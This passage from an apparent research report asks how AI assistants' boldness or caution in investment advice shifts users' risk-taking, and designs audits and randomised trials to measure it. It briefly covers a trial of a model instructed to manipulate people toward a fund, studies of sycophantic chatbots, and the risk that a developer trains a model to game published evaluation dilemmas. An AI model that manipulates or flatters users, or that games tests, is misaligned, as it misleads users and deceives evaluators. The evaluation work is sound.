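Some null results may also come from experiments that were too small. Shareholdings vary between people by much more than the two points estimated above for users of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an experiment with a few hundred participants could easily miss a difference of that size.

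## When is a shift in someone's risk-taking a harm?

In the opening example, the same saver ends up with 58% in shares after asking the bold assistant and 46% after asking the cautious one. If exactly one percentage suits this saver best, at least one assistant has left them six or more points away from it, but we can't tell which. If a range of percentages would suit them equally well, both results could fall within it. Investment performance may not show which shift was harmful either. In Choi and colleagues' pension experiment, bold and cautious advice led to different amounts of risk but no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. To call either shift a harm, we need a standard for what the adviser should have recommended.

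### One saver and three standards

An adviser could try to match the user's own risk attitude, recommend whatever best serves the user's goals, or lay out the options without recommending one.

Suppose a 35-year-old has $10,000 to invest until she retires at 65, and says she couldn't stand to lose more than about 15% of it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, reproduce three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, with their hypothetical performance from 1970 to 2014. The last column below simply applies each annual return for 30 years and ignores inflation and fees:

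| Portfolio | In shares | Return per year | Largest loss | $10,000 after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 14.0% | $103,000 |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 32.3% | $148,000 |
| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 44.4% | $174,000 |

An adviser who matches her attitude would recommend the conservative portfolio, the only one whose largest loss stayed below 15%. An adviser who focuses on her goals would point out that she won't need the money for 30 years and that, if past returns continued, the conservative portfolio would leave her with about $45,000 less than the moderate one. An adviser who recommends nothing would show her the table and let her choose.

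Matching her attitude to risk is hard because she may have conflicting fears. She dislikes seeing her savings fall, but she may also dread being poor at 75, and a portfolio that protects her from short-term losses makes poverty later more likely. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that an adviser who wants to defer to such a client must still decide which fear to defer to.

Judging a shift by whether it serves her goals has its own difficulties. The moderate portfolio won't get her to $148,000 if she would sell everything after a 32% fall. This standard also doesn't keep the adviser's risk attitude out of the decision. Moving from the moderate to the aggressive portfolio adds $26,000 to the projection and deepens the largest loss from 32% to 44%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much someone minds the loss, so an adviser who says that 80% in shares "best serves her goals" has already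 taken a view on risk.

### Why a list of options is not neutral

Listing the options seems to avoid these problems, but which option counts as the most cautious then depends on what the list includes. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the experts behind the Schwab table left out portfolios entirely in shares or entirely in bonds. If those two were added, 30% in shares would no longer be the most cautious choice.

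The saver's choice also depends on which columns they see. A saver shown only the final amounts has little reason to pick the conservative portfolio, but would have little reason to pick anything else if shown only the largest losses. US law requires workplace pension plans to show one-, five- and ten-year returns for funds without a fixed return. That makes funds easier to compare, but ten years is only a third of the time this saver has left.

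Order can also change people's answers, as it did on Yan and colleagues' risk questionnaires, and an assistant that lists portfolios has to put one of them first.

A list with no recommendation also doesn't help the saver correct any mistake she has made about the odds. Listing options works best for someone who understands them, but many people ask for advice because they don't.

### Should an adviser defer to the client's attitude?

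Philosophers have discussed the closely related question of how to take risks on another person's behalf. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, uses the example of a patient with two possible treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A risk-neutral patient would choose the second treatment, but it doesn't seem irrational to give up an extra 0.2 years on average to rule out the worst outcome.

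The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for both choices. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is:

value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function *r* captures the person's risk attitude. A risk-neutral person uses the chance as it stands, so the gamble is worth −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8 years, which is better than a certain loss of 2 years. A cautious person gives the better outcome less weight. If their *r* squares the chance, 0.9 becomes 0.81 and the gamble is worth about −3.4 years, so they take the certain loss. Anyone who treats the 90% chance as less than about 89% will prefer to lose the two years, so even slight caution changes the choice.

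If both choices are reasonable, a doctor deciding for a patient needs to know which risk attitude to apply, as well as the odds and the value of each outcome. Thoma describes three positions. On the first, the doctor may use any reasonable risk attitude, including their own. On the second, everyone must use the same attitude when choosing for others, such as risk neutrality. On the third, the doctor should defer to the patient's attitude.

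Buchak takes deference to be the intuitive answer. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk-seeking patients?* describes a similar argument by Nicholas Makins, who thinks that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes. The philosopher Luc Bovens disagrees, arguing that a decision-maker may reasonably be more cautious than the patient because the decision-maker would feel responsible if things went badly. Thoma replies that if the decision-maker's own attitude counts, it is unclear why only caution should count. In practice, people don't generally defer. In a meta-analysis that Thoma cites, people's choices for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose.

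Thoma argues that much depends on what a risk attitude is. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with a financial adviser who secretly makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to make sure they had enough money, they have lost nothing they cared about. If they also minded the risk itself, the adviser exposed them to something they wanted to avoid, even though the bet paid off. The case for deferring to people's risk attitudes is strong if they care about risk for its own sake, but much weaker if caution is only a means to an end, because a cautious person might then be happy for someone else to be more daring on their behalf.

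The 35-year-old could be either kind of person. If 30 years of watching her savings rise and fall would make her miserable, an assistant that talks her into the moderate portfolio may harm her even if she retires richer. If she is cautious only because she thinks it will keep her out of poverty in old age, the same advice probably helps her. Her choices in a lottery task would look the same in both cases, so the assistant would have to ask her why she is cautious.

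An adviser also has less power than a doctor who decides for an unconscious patient, because the client can say no. In work funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between proxies and tools among AI systems that act with little supervision. A proxy represents its user, for example by sending emails in their name, and should take the risks the user would take. A tool only has to produce good results, so its developer may set its risk attitude, as long as users can choose between tools and see their track records. A chatbot that answers questions about pensions is closer to a tool. If the user lets it place trades in their name, the case for deferring to the user's risk attitude becomes stronger.

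### What to assume when the user hasn't said

Often the adviser doesn't know the other person's attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes that we then assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In one of her examples, a driver who takes others to work finds that the seat belts in the back are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but could have the belts repaired and arrive late without asking, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

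Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose planner is too cautious has lost a chance of a better retirement and can reasonably complain. They argue that treating the first harm as much worse than the second assumes a strong aversion to risk, which is what is in dispute.

Buchak has since suggested a justification that treats a person's possible futures rather like different people and gives priority to the worst off. Buchak (2026) defends this link between taking risks for others and distributing benefits fairly. But Thoma notes that such an argument would seem to require caution even for someone we know to be bolder about risk, and Buchak wants to defer to that person.

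Caution is also not obviously kinder to people in trouble. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that a riskier choice for someone else is sometimes permissible, and is easier to justify when all of that person's options are bad. For example, if someone's savings will run out in five years under any safe plan, a riskier plan that might make them last may be better.

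The objection to a cautious default seems right for long-term savings, where taking too little risk can cost as much as taking too much. It is less convincing for decisions that could ruin someone, such as borrowing to buy shares. A chatbot can also ask the user, which the driver in the example didn't do, perhaps because there wasn't time. A default is defensible when the user can't or won't answer, but otherwise asking is better and takes about ten seconds.

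### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Both companies want to leave risky but legal choices to the user, and they treat excessive caution as a fault.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy where this is safe and feasible, and to give them the information to make their own decisions. In one example, a user chopping vegetables asks whether their technique is right. OpenAI approves of a reply that points out their loose grip and rejects one that only recommends professional guidance. It also rejects a warning about a pan that has been left on the stove but isn't yet smoking. The main changes in the document's August 2026 update, as listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), concern teenagers, false premises and models' limits, not financial risk.

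Under Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, Claude may express concern if someone decides on "a risky personal venture" but should respect that the decision is theirs. Anthropic also wants to avoid poor answers to medical, legal and financial questions "out of excessive caution", and considers the risk of too much caution as real as the risk of harm.

Anthropic's principles are clearest about people who have already made up their minds. The 35-year-old is asking because she hasn't, and the principles support different kinds of advice for her. Respect for her autonomy favours advice that matches her attitude to risk, concern for her "long-term flourishing" favours advice that serves her goals, and the instruction that Claude should be wary of promoting its own views favours a list of options. A developer could follow all of these principles in good faith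 and still produce either a bold or a cautious adviser.

Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so the documents are evidence only of the behavior the developers want.

### The duty of suitability

Financial regulation is more specific. In the US and the EU, firms that make personal investment recommendations must find out about the client's finances, goals and tolerance for risk, and have good grounds to believe that the recommendation suits them. This *duty of suitability* combines matching the client's attitude to risk with serving their goals. The rules don't specify exactly how to weigh the two when they conflict, as they do for the 35-year-old.

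Such rules can protect people from one error more than the other. The rules on Yan and colleagues' Chinese robo-adviser kept clients out of products too risky for their category, but not out of products that were too safe. This resembles Buchak's cautious default and is open to the same objection.

Whether the duty covers a general chatbot depends on the country's law, especially on what counts as a personal recommendation and who is making it. Developers have a reason to keep their assistants to general information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's document, lists a rule called "Provide information without giving regulated advice". An assistant can easily break such a rule in conversation. If it knows a user's age, income and savings and replies that 60% in shares sounds right, it has made a personal recommendation in the ordinary sense.

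The duty is a useful benchmark even where the law doesn't apply. A human adviser or a chatbot would fail it by recommending a portfolio without asking about losses or time horizon.

### Why scale matters

Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining that 1,000 users send Claude the same message, because its answer is then more like a policy than an individual choice. Suppose 1,000 savers ask how much to hold in shares and say nothing else, and that 40% would suit half of them and 80% the other half. If the assistant tells everyone 60%, the advice is 20 points off for all 1,000. If it follows Buchak's cautious default and tells everyone 40%, the advice is right for half and 40 points too low for the rest. Thousands of human advisers would also make mistakes, but their mistakes would vary.

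The 20-point gap that Foerster and colleagues found between Canadian advisers at the 25th and 75th percentiles gives a rough idea of the difference. If advisers' leanings follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 15 points. When the leanings are independent of each other, the typical size of the average leaning across all clients is:

15 points × √(sum of the squared market shares)

With 10,000 advisers who each have 0.01% of the clients, this is 0.15 points, because bold and cautious advisers almost cancel out. With a single assistant whose leaning is as variable as an adviser's, it is the full 15 points, and with three assistants that have 60%, 20% and 20% of the users, it is 15 × √0.44, or about 10 points. Having a few competitors helps much less than having thousands of advisers. The 15 points are probably too high, because some of the spread between advisers was noise, but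 the proportions would be the same with a smaller number.

Leanings that advisers share don't cancel out, however many advisers there are. If a tenth of the variance in the example were common to all 10,000, the typical average leaning would be nearly 5 points instead of 0.15. The Canadian advisers shared some mistakes, such as a preference for expensive funds. AI assistants may have more in common, since they are trained on similar text. In the audit of invented clients, the recommendations from three companies' models agreed for most clients. Some of that agreement may reflect good advice, and it doesn't show that people's decisions would also be correlated.

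An individual client is no better off because advisers' effects cancel out on average. In the Canadian example, the average client's portfolio differs by about 12 points, in one direction or the other, from what it would have been with a neutral adviser. An assistant that moved all its users 5 points in the same direction would do less harm to a typical person than those advisers do, but it would shift society's total risk far more.

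That total matters because the losses happen at the same time. If 10 million savers with $50,000 each held 5 percentage points more of their savings in shares than suited them, they would have an extra $25 billion in the market, and a 30% fall would cost them an extra $7.5 billion. If many of them then asked the same assistant whether to sell, their trades could push prices down further, though this is conjecture.

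A shared leaning can also change overnight. In the pension experiment, GPT-4 Turbo was the bold adviser and GPT-4o the cautious one, so a company that replaced the first with the second could make its advice more cautious for every user at once without anyone intending it. But a shared leaning is also easier to correct once someone notices it, because the developer has to change one model rather than the habits of 10,000 advisers.

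## What evaluation could detect the effect?

A developer can correct a shared leaning only after someone has measured it. No single test covers every step from a model's risk attitude to a user's decision, so an evaluation needs several stages, with the cheapest first:

| Stage | What evaluators do | What they learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model tests | Give models questionnaires and written dilemmas | Which models tend to be bolder | How much risk a model recommends to a particular user |
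| 2. Advice audit | Send the same users' questions to several models | How far the recommendations differ, and for whom | Whether anyone follows them |
| 3. Randomised trial | Assign people to a bold model, a cautious model or no advice | How much the advice changes risk-taking | Whether the change lasts |
| 4. Follow-up | Test the same people weeks later without the model | Whether their attitudes or beliefs have changed | What years of use would do |

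If two models give almost the same advice in the audit, there is little reason to pay for a trial that compares them.

### Testing the model alone

Questionnaires and written dilemmas suit the first stage better than small lottery tasks, on which many current models get identical scores.

An evaluation needs more than one answer per question, because a model's answers can vary. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Gemini's answers about its risk profile were very consistent, while GPT's varied the most of the three model families tested. Fish and colleagues asked each model most of their questions ten times.

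The dilemmas should resemble what users ask. People paid to describe a dilemma may write differently from people who want help, so Fish and colleagues also used 26 requests from public collections of chatbot conversations. Evaluators should write some new dilemmas for each round and keep them private. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to give moderate answers to the published dilemmas without changing the advice it gives users.

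### Auditing the advice

An audit needs to give every model the same users and change one trait at a time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran such an audit in *Same Person, Different Advice*, using seven models and data on 800 American households. Each household had reported in a national survey, in 2007 and again in 2009, how much financial risk it was willing to take. The researchers described each household to the models twice, changing only that answer.

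The recommended share in stocks changed by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the researchers sent the same prompt twice, the share changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without these repeats, they could not have told how much of the change came from the user's answer and how much from random variation in the model's replies.

An audit should also check that the advice follows the user's stated risk attitude, but a stronger response is not always better. In the survey, 41% of households chose a different answer two years later. Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula from the theory of psychological testing to estimate how much of such a change to believe:

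believable share of a change = (r − R²) / (1 − R²)

*r* is the correlation between the two answers, 0.47, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the household's age, wealth and other facts predict, 0.21. The result is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If a household's answer moves by one level on the four-level scale, the best estimate of its true attitude moves by a third of a level. This calculation treats changes in answers between the surveys as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis probably changed some people's attitudes.

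The audit should report separately how bold a model's advice is and how strongly it responds to the user. Suppose one assistant recommends 20%, 50% and 80% in shares to a cautious, a moderate and a bold client, and another recommends 40%, 50% and 60%. Both average 50%, but the second recommends twice as much in shares to the cautious client. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) likewise recommends testing models client by client instead of relying on averages. It describes an expanded version of Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study with nine models. Most were more cautious than the human advisers, but some newer ones recommended more risk.

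The audit should run for several turns, because an assistant may ask a question before it gives advice. In a scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, some clients gave an answer about risk that they would correct if asked. One clarifying question cut the resulting change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. An audit that scored only first replies would miss this benefit. The script can also raise the same objection with every assistant, such as "that sounds too risky", to show which ones change their advice in response.

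Identical prompts leave out differences in how real users word their questions. Choukhmane and colleagues found that these differences accounted for much of the gender gap in advice. Evaluators can include them by collecting prompts from many people and sending each one to every model.

### A trial with a bold model, a cautious model and no advice

The third stage tests whether people act on the difference. Participants should be people who face the decision in real life, such as workers who choose their own pension funds. They would first divide a sum of money among several funds. The researchers would then randomly assign them to talk to a bold model, talk to a cautious model or get no advice, and everyone would divide the money again.

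The final choice should affect participants' pay. For example, the researchers could give everyone $50 to invest and pay a random tenth of them whatever their portfolio is worth after a simulated year. It would be hard to justify assigning someone a bold adviser for their actual pension, so a trial has to use small stakes, and people may behave differently with their life savings.

The researchers should save the conversations as well as the choices. If the two groups' choices barely differ, people may have ignored the advice, or the bold model may have recommended less risk once people started objecting, so that both groups got similar advice. Researchers could tell which happened only by reading the conversations.

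### What does the group without advice add?

Comparing two advised groups reveals the difference between the advisers, but not what either one does to people. Suppose the average saver ends with 58% in shares after talking to the bold model and 46% after talking to the cautious one. The effect of each model depends on what savers would have chosen without it:

| Average without advice | Effect of the bold model | Effect of the cautious model |
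|---|---|---|
| 40% | +18 points | +6 points |
| 50% | +8 points | −4 points |
| 62% | −4 points | −16 points |

The two models differ by 12 points in every row, but both make people bolder in the first row and more cautious in the last.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows how much such a group can change the conclusion. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money between investments. They first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with the same chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

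People who had leaned in opposite directions ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, than after no chat. The more sycophantic version reduced this convergence but did not detectably drive people apart. Without the no-chat group, readers could easily have concluded that sycophantic chatbots push people towards extremes. Of 249 researchers who predicted the ordinary chatbot's effect, 82% expected it to push people apart, which is a good reason to run the experiment instead of relying on expert opinion.

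The group without advice should also get a second chance to choose, because people may change their minds on a second look even without advice. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, the group without advice made its final decision directly, while the advised groups first stated a preference. Stating a preference might itself have influenced the final decision.

People may get no advice because they have no AI assistant or because they don't ask the one they have. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial of four common decision-making biases with 3,793 British and American adults. One group had no AI, one had to click to see the AI's advice, one saw the advice automatically and one saw advice that encouraged reflection. The group that had to click is closest to ordinary life, where many people with access to an assistant won't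 ask it. A trial that shows everyone the advice measures its effect on people who read it, which is larger than the average effect across everyone with access.

### Why vary one model instead of comparing two products?

A trial comparing Grok's users with ChatGPT's would not show that a risk attitude had transferred, because the two assistants differ in more than their willingness to take risks. One may write longer answers, sound more confident, forecast higher returns or concede more easily when a user objects. If Grok's users took more risk, any of these differences could be the reason. The comparison would still help someone choosing between the products.

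Researchers can isolate the effect of risk attitude by making several versions of one model that differ in risk attitude and as little else as possible. The simplest method is to instruct the model to be bold or cautious, though users may override the instruction during the conversation. Fine-tuning and steering, which alters a model's internal activations, are harder to override.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used steering to vary how much a model sought a personal relationship with its users. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 (70B), from cold and formal to very warm. When 297 people tested the versions before the main trials, relationship-seeking rose steadily across them while the text stayed about equally coherent.

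A trial of risk attitudes would need a similar check. Raters should find that one version recommends more risk than another, but not that it is more confident, more detailed or better informed. Steering might also change the model's beliefs about the odds. This may have happened when Zhu and colleagues steered a model towards risk and its risk ratings fell. To limit this, researchers could give every version the same forecasts of returns and ask each one to state the forecasts behind its advice.

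Using more than two versions would also show whether moderate risk attitudes transfer more than extreme ones. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, people found the moderately relationship-seeking versions the most engaging and likeable. Risk could follow a similar pattern if users dismissed very bold advice. A trial with only the two extremes would then give a misleading estimate for ordinary assistants, which are somewhere in between.

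### How many people would the trial need?

The calculation can start from Choi and colleagues' pension experiment, in which the volatility of final portfolios differed by 2.15 percentage points between people who saw the bold recommendation and people who saw the cautious one. With 400 people, the standard error of this estimate was 0.266 points.

Real assistants may differ much less. If the gap in advice were a tenth as large and the pass-through stayed the same, the expected shift would be only 0.21 points. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the effect then has to be 2.8 times its standard error, so the standard error must fall to about 0.077 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, which gives:

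people needed = 400 × (0.266 / 0.077)² ≈ 4,800

With only 400 people, the researchers would detect a shift this small about 13% of the time. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| Gap in advice, compared with the pension experiment | Expected shift in volatility | People needed in the two advised groups |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.15 points | about 50 |
| Half | 1.07 points | about 190 |
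| A quarter | 0.54 points | about 770 |
| A tenth | 0.21 points | about 4,800 |

Adding an equally large group without advice would raise the last figure to 7,200. If people without advice end up halfway between the two advised groups, each model's own effect is half the difference between those groups, and detecting it takes four times as many people per group.

Live conversations would probably increase the sample sizes needed, because people assigned to the same model would receive different advice. Recording first choices reduces them, because people's portfolios differ greatly before any advice, and comparing each person with their own starting point removes much of that variation. Choi and colleagues' results for the position of each portfolio between the two recommendations imply that ignoring first choices would more than double the sample needed for the same precision.

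An evaluation would need roughly 2,000 people to detect the effect of the six-point difference between the shareholdings that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommend. This estimate assumes that money in shares behaves like the money in high-risk products in the pension experiment.

A smaller trial could use two versions of a model with clearly different risk attitudes to estimate the pass-through, which is the fraction of that difference that appears in the choices of the people they advise. Multiplying the pass-through by the gap that an audit finds between real assistants would then give an estimate of those assistants' effect. A few hundred people might be enough for the trial. The estimate assumes that the pass-through is the same for small and large gaps. A trial with intermediate versions could check this, but it would need more people.

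### Testing the same people later without the model

A few weeks after the trial, the researchers would invite everyone back and give them no AI advice. Participants would repeat a lottery task, say what returns they expect from shares and make a new investment decision with different funds. The lottery choices and expected returns would help separate a change in risk attitude from a change in beliefs. Using different funds would keep the researchers from mistaking inertia for a lasting effect.

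Changes in users' beliefs may well last. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that a chatbot built to correct financial misconceptions produced a significant and lasting shift away from them. Such a result would not show a change in the users' willingness to take risks.

The group without advice matters even more in the follow-up than in the main trial, because people's answers about risk change on their own. Bakshi and colleagues examined 171 people who rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, and 36% changed their rating by at least two points. Random assignment should spread such changes evenly across the groups, but they still make a small effect harder to detect. For *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of personalised chatbots, the researchers planned for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference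 of 0.3 standard deviations. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nine times as many people, or about 3,400 per group.

Keeping people in the study seems feasible, since about 95% of Luettgau and colleagues' participants came back after two to three weeks. Researchers should still compare dropout rates between groups, because participants who lost money on bold advice might be less keen to return.

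One conversation may also be a poor guide to months of use. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' main trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Kirk and colleagues also ran a single-conversation trial to compare with the month-long one. A trial of risk advice could make the same comparison to see whether users gradually learn to discount a bold assistant's advice or come to share its attitude.

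### Can simulated users replace people?

In audits with several turns, a language model can play the user. It can hold thousands of conversations at little cost and, unlike a fixed script, can respond to unexpected questions. But simulated users differ from real users in ways that matter for advice about risk.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users tend to disclose more about themselves than real users do and are more easily satisfied. If a simulated saver volunteers their age, debts and fear of losses, the assistant can tailor its advice. Advice to a real saver who leaves these out depends more on the assistant's own assumptions, so simulated users could hide differences between models. But a simulated saver who accepts the first answer gives the assistant fewer reasons to soften its advice, which could exaggerate the differences, and we can't know in advance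 which error would be larger.

Simulated users are also more polite than real ones. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), words such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39% of simulated users' turns and 20% of real users' turns. The simulated users asked questions roughly twice as often. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap in behavior. The size of the gap varied between model families.

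Better simulators may help. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that training a simulator on real users' messages generally brought it closer to their behaviour, and *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap* found that combining two simulators with different strengths came closer than using either alone. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates how simulated users behave from whether automatic judgments of a conversation match people's own. A more realistic writing style addresses only the first problem.

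A simulated user's final decision is the weakest evidence. The model playing the saver has its own risk attitude, so its choice of portfolio may be better evidence about the model than about people. Simulated users can help find faults in an audit before real people take part, but they can't replace people in a trial.

### Model updates as natural experiments

A trial measures behaviour in an artificial setting. Researchers could also study real decisions when a company replaces one model with another, because users do not choose the timing.

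They would first audit both versions to find out how the advice changed. They would then compare the change in the users' investments with the change among users of an assistant that stayed the same:

effect = (after − before, updated assistant) − (after − before, other assistant)

Suppose the new version recommends holding 10 percentage points less in shares. People who ask it for investment advice go from 55% in shares to 52%, while people who ask the other assistant go from 54% to 53%. Subtracting the second group's change adjusts for events that affected everyone, such as a fall in share prices. The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points, a fifth of the change in advice.

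Researchers should focus on people who were already asking about investments before the update. If only one user in 20 asks, an effect of 2 points among them is 0.1 points across all users, which would be very hard to detect. Researchers should also repeat the analysis for a date on which nothing changed. If that also shows an apparent effect, the two groups were probably moving apart for other reasons.

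An update usually changes more than a model's risk attitude. The new version may also write more clearly or refuse fewer questions, so comparing users before and after the update measures the effect of all these changes together. The update could also coincide with a new investment feature or a rival's release. The company could separate the update's effect from those events by first giving the new version to a random tenth of users, making the update a randomised trial.

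### Splitting the variation between model and user

Records from people who use several assistants would allow another approach, similar to the adviser fixed effects that Foerster and colleagues estimated in Canada:

riskiness of a choice = user's effect + assistant's effect + effect of the date + unexplained remainder

An evaluation could test whether people's risk-taking changes when they switch assistants. If someone has only ever used Claude, an evaluator can't tell from their records how much of their boldness is their own and how much comes from Claude. But people may also switch because they already plan to take more risk. Someone about to start a business, for example, might look for a bolder assistant, and then both the plan and the assistant would increase their risk-taking. As in the Canadian study, the best cases are people who switch for an unrelated reason, such as their employer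 changing suppliers.

Both field methods need people's conversations with an assistant and their bank records, but the company behind the assistant rarely has the bank records, and the bank doesn't have the conversations. Linking the two would create a very sensitive record of a person's money, health and worries. Removing names would not fully protect people, since a rare illness and a home town may be enough to identify someone.

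A study of model updates can avoid most of this, because it needs data only on which assistant people use, whether they ask it about investments and how their investments change. Volunteers could report the first two and let their bank share the third. Measuring the split between model and user requires more detailed records, which researchers could link in a secure system that releases only group averages. In either case, people who agree to share financial data may differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone.

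### What have laboratories and safety institutes tested?

AI developers and government institutes already run large trials of how AI influences people. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied nearly 100,000 participants, according to Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, with work on deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. The AI Security Institute describes its persuasion experiments as tests of what makes conversational AI effective, such as model size, personalisation and rhetorical strategy. The main outcomes of these and similar trials are not risk-taking:

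| Trial | Organisation | People | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | AI Security Institute | 2,302 | Following personal advice, well-being |
| Kirk and colleagues | AI Security Institute and University of Oxford | 3,534 | Engagement, attachment, well-being |
| *Tailored to you* | Google DeepMind | 992 | Closeness to the AI, reliance, sharing of personal information |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Behavioural Insights Team | 3,793 | Four biases in decision-making |

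A Google DeepMind trial comes closer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, across public policy, health and finance. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a stable fund and a riskier one. They then either talked to the model, which had instructions to promote one of the funds, or read cards that favoured one, and divided the money again.

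The researchers recorded how much risk people chose before and after a conversation, but they scored whether people moved further towards the promoted fund or crossed the halfway point to favour it. Someone who went from 80% in the risky fund to 55% after hearing the case for the stable one would not count as having changed sides, despite taking much less risk. The main results also combine people who heard the case for the risky fund with those who heard the case for the stable one. And because the task was to maximise profit over five years, a participant's answer may reflect which fund they expected to earn more rather than how much risk they wanted to take.

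Participants could also keep a small bonus ($1 in the US) or invest some or all of it in their chosen strategy, believing that the investment might double, stay the same or halve. More of them invested after talking to the model than after reading the cards. This choice measures risk-taking, but the researchers used it to test commitment to the strategy. The cards were also slanted, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how its effect compares with getting no advice.

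The trial would need only a few changes to measure whether a risk attitude transfers. The researchers could have people advised by a bold or a cautious version of the model, instead of one instructed to promote a fund. They could also ask people to choose the mix of funds they would want for themselves, and add a group that gets no advice. The main result would be the average percentage that each group puts in the riskier fund.
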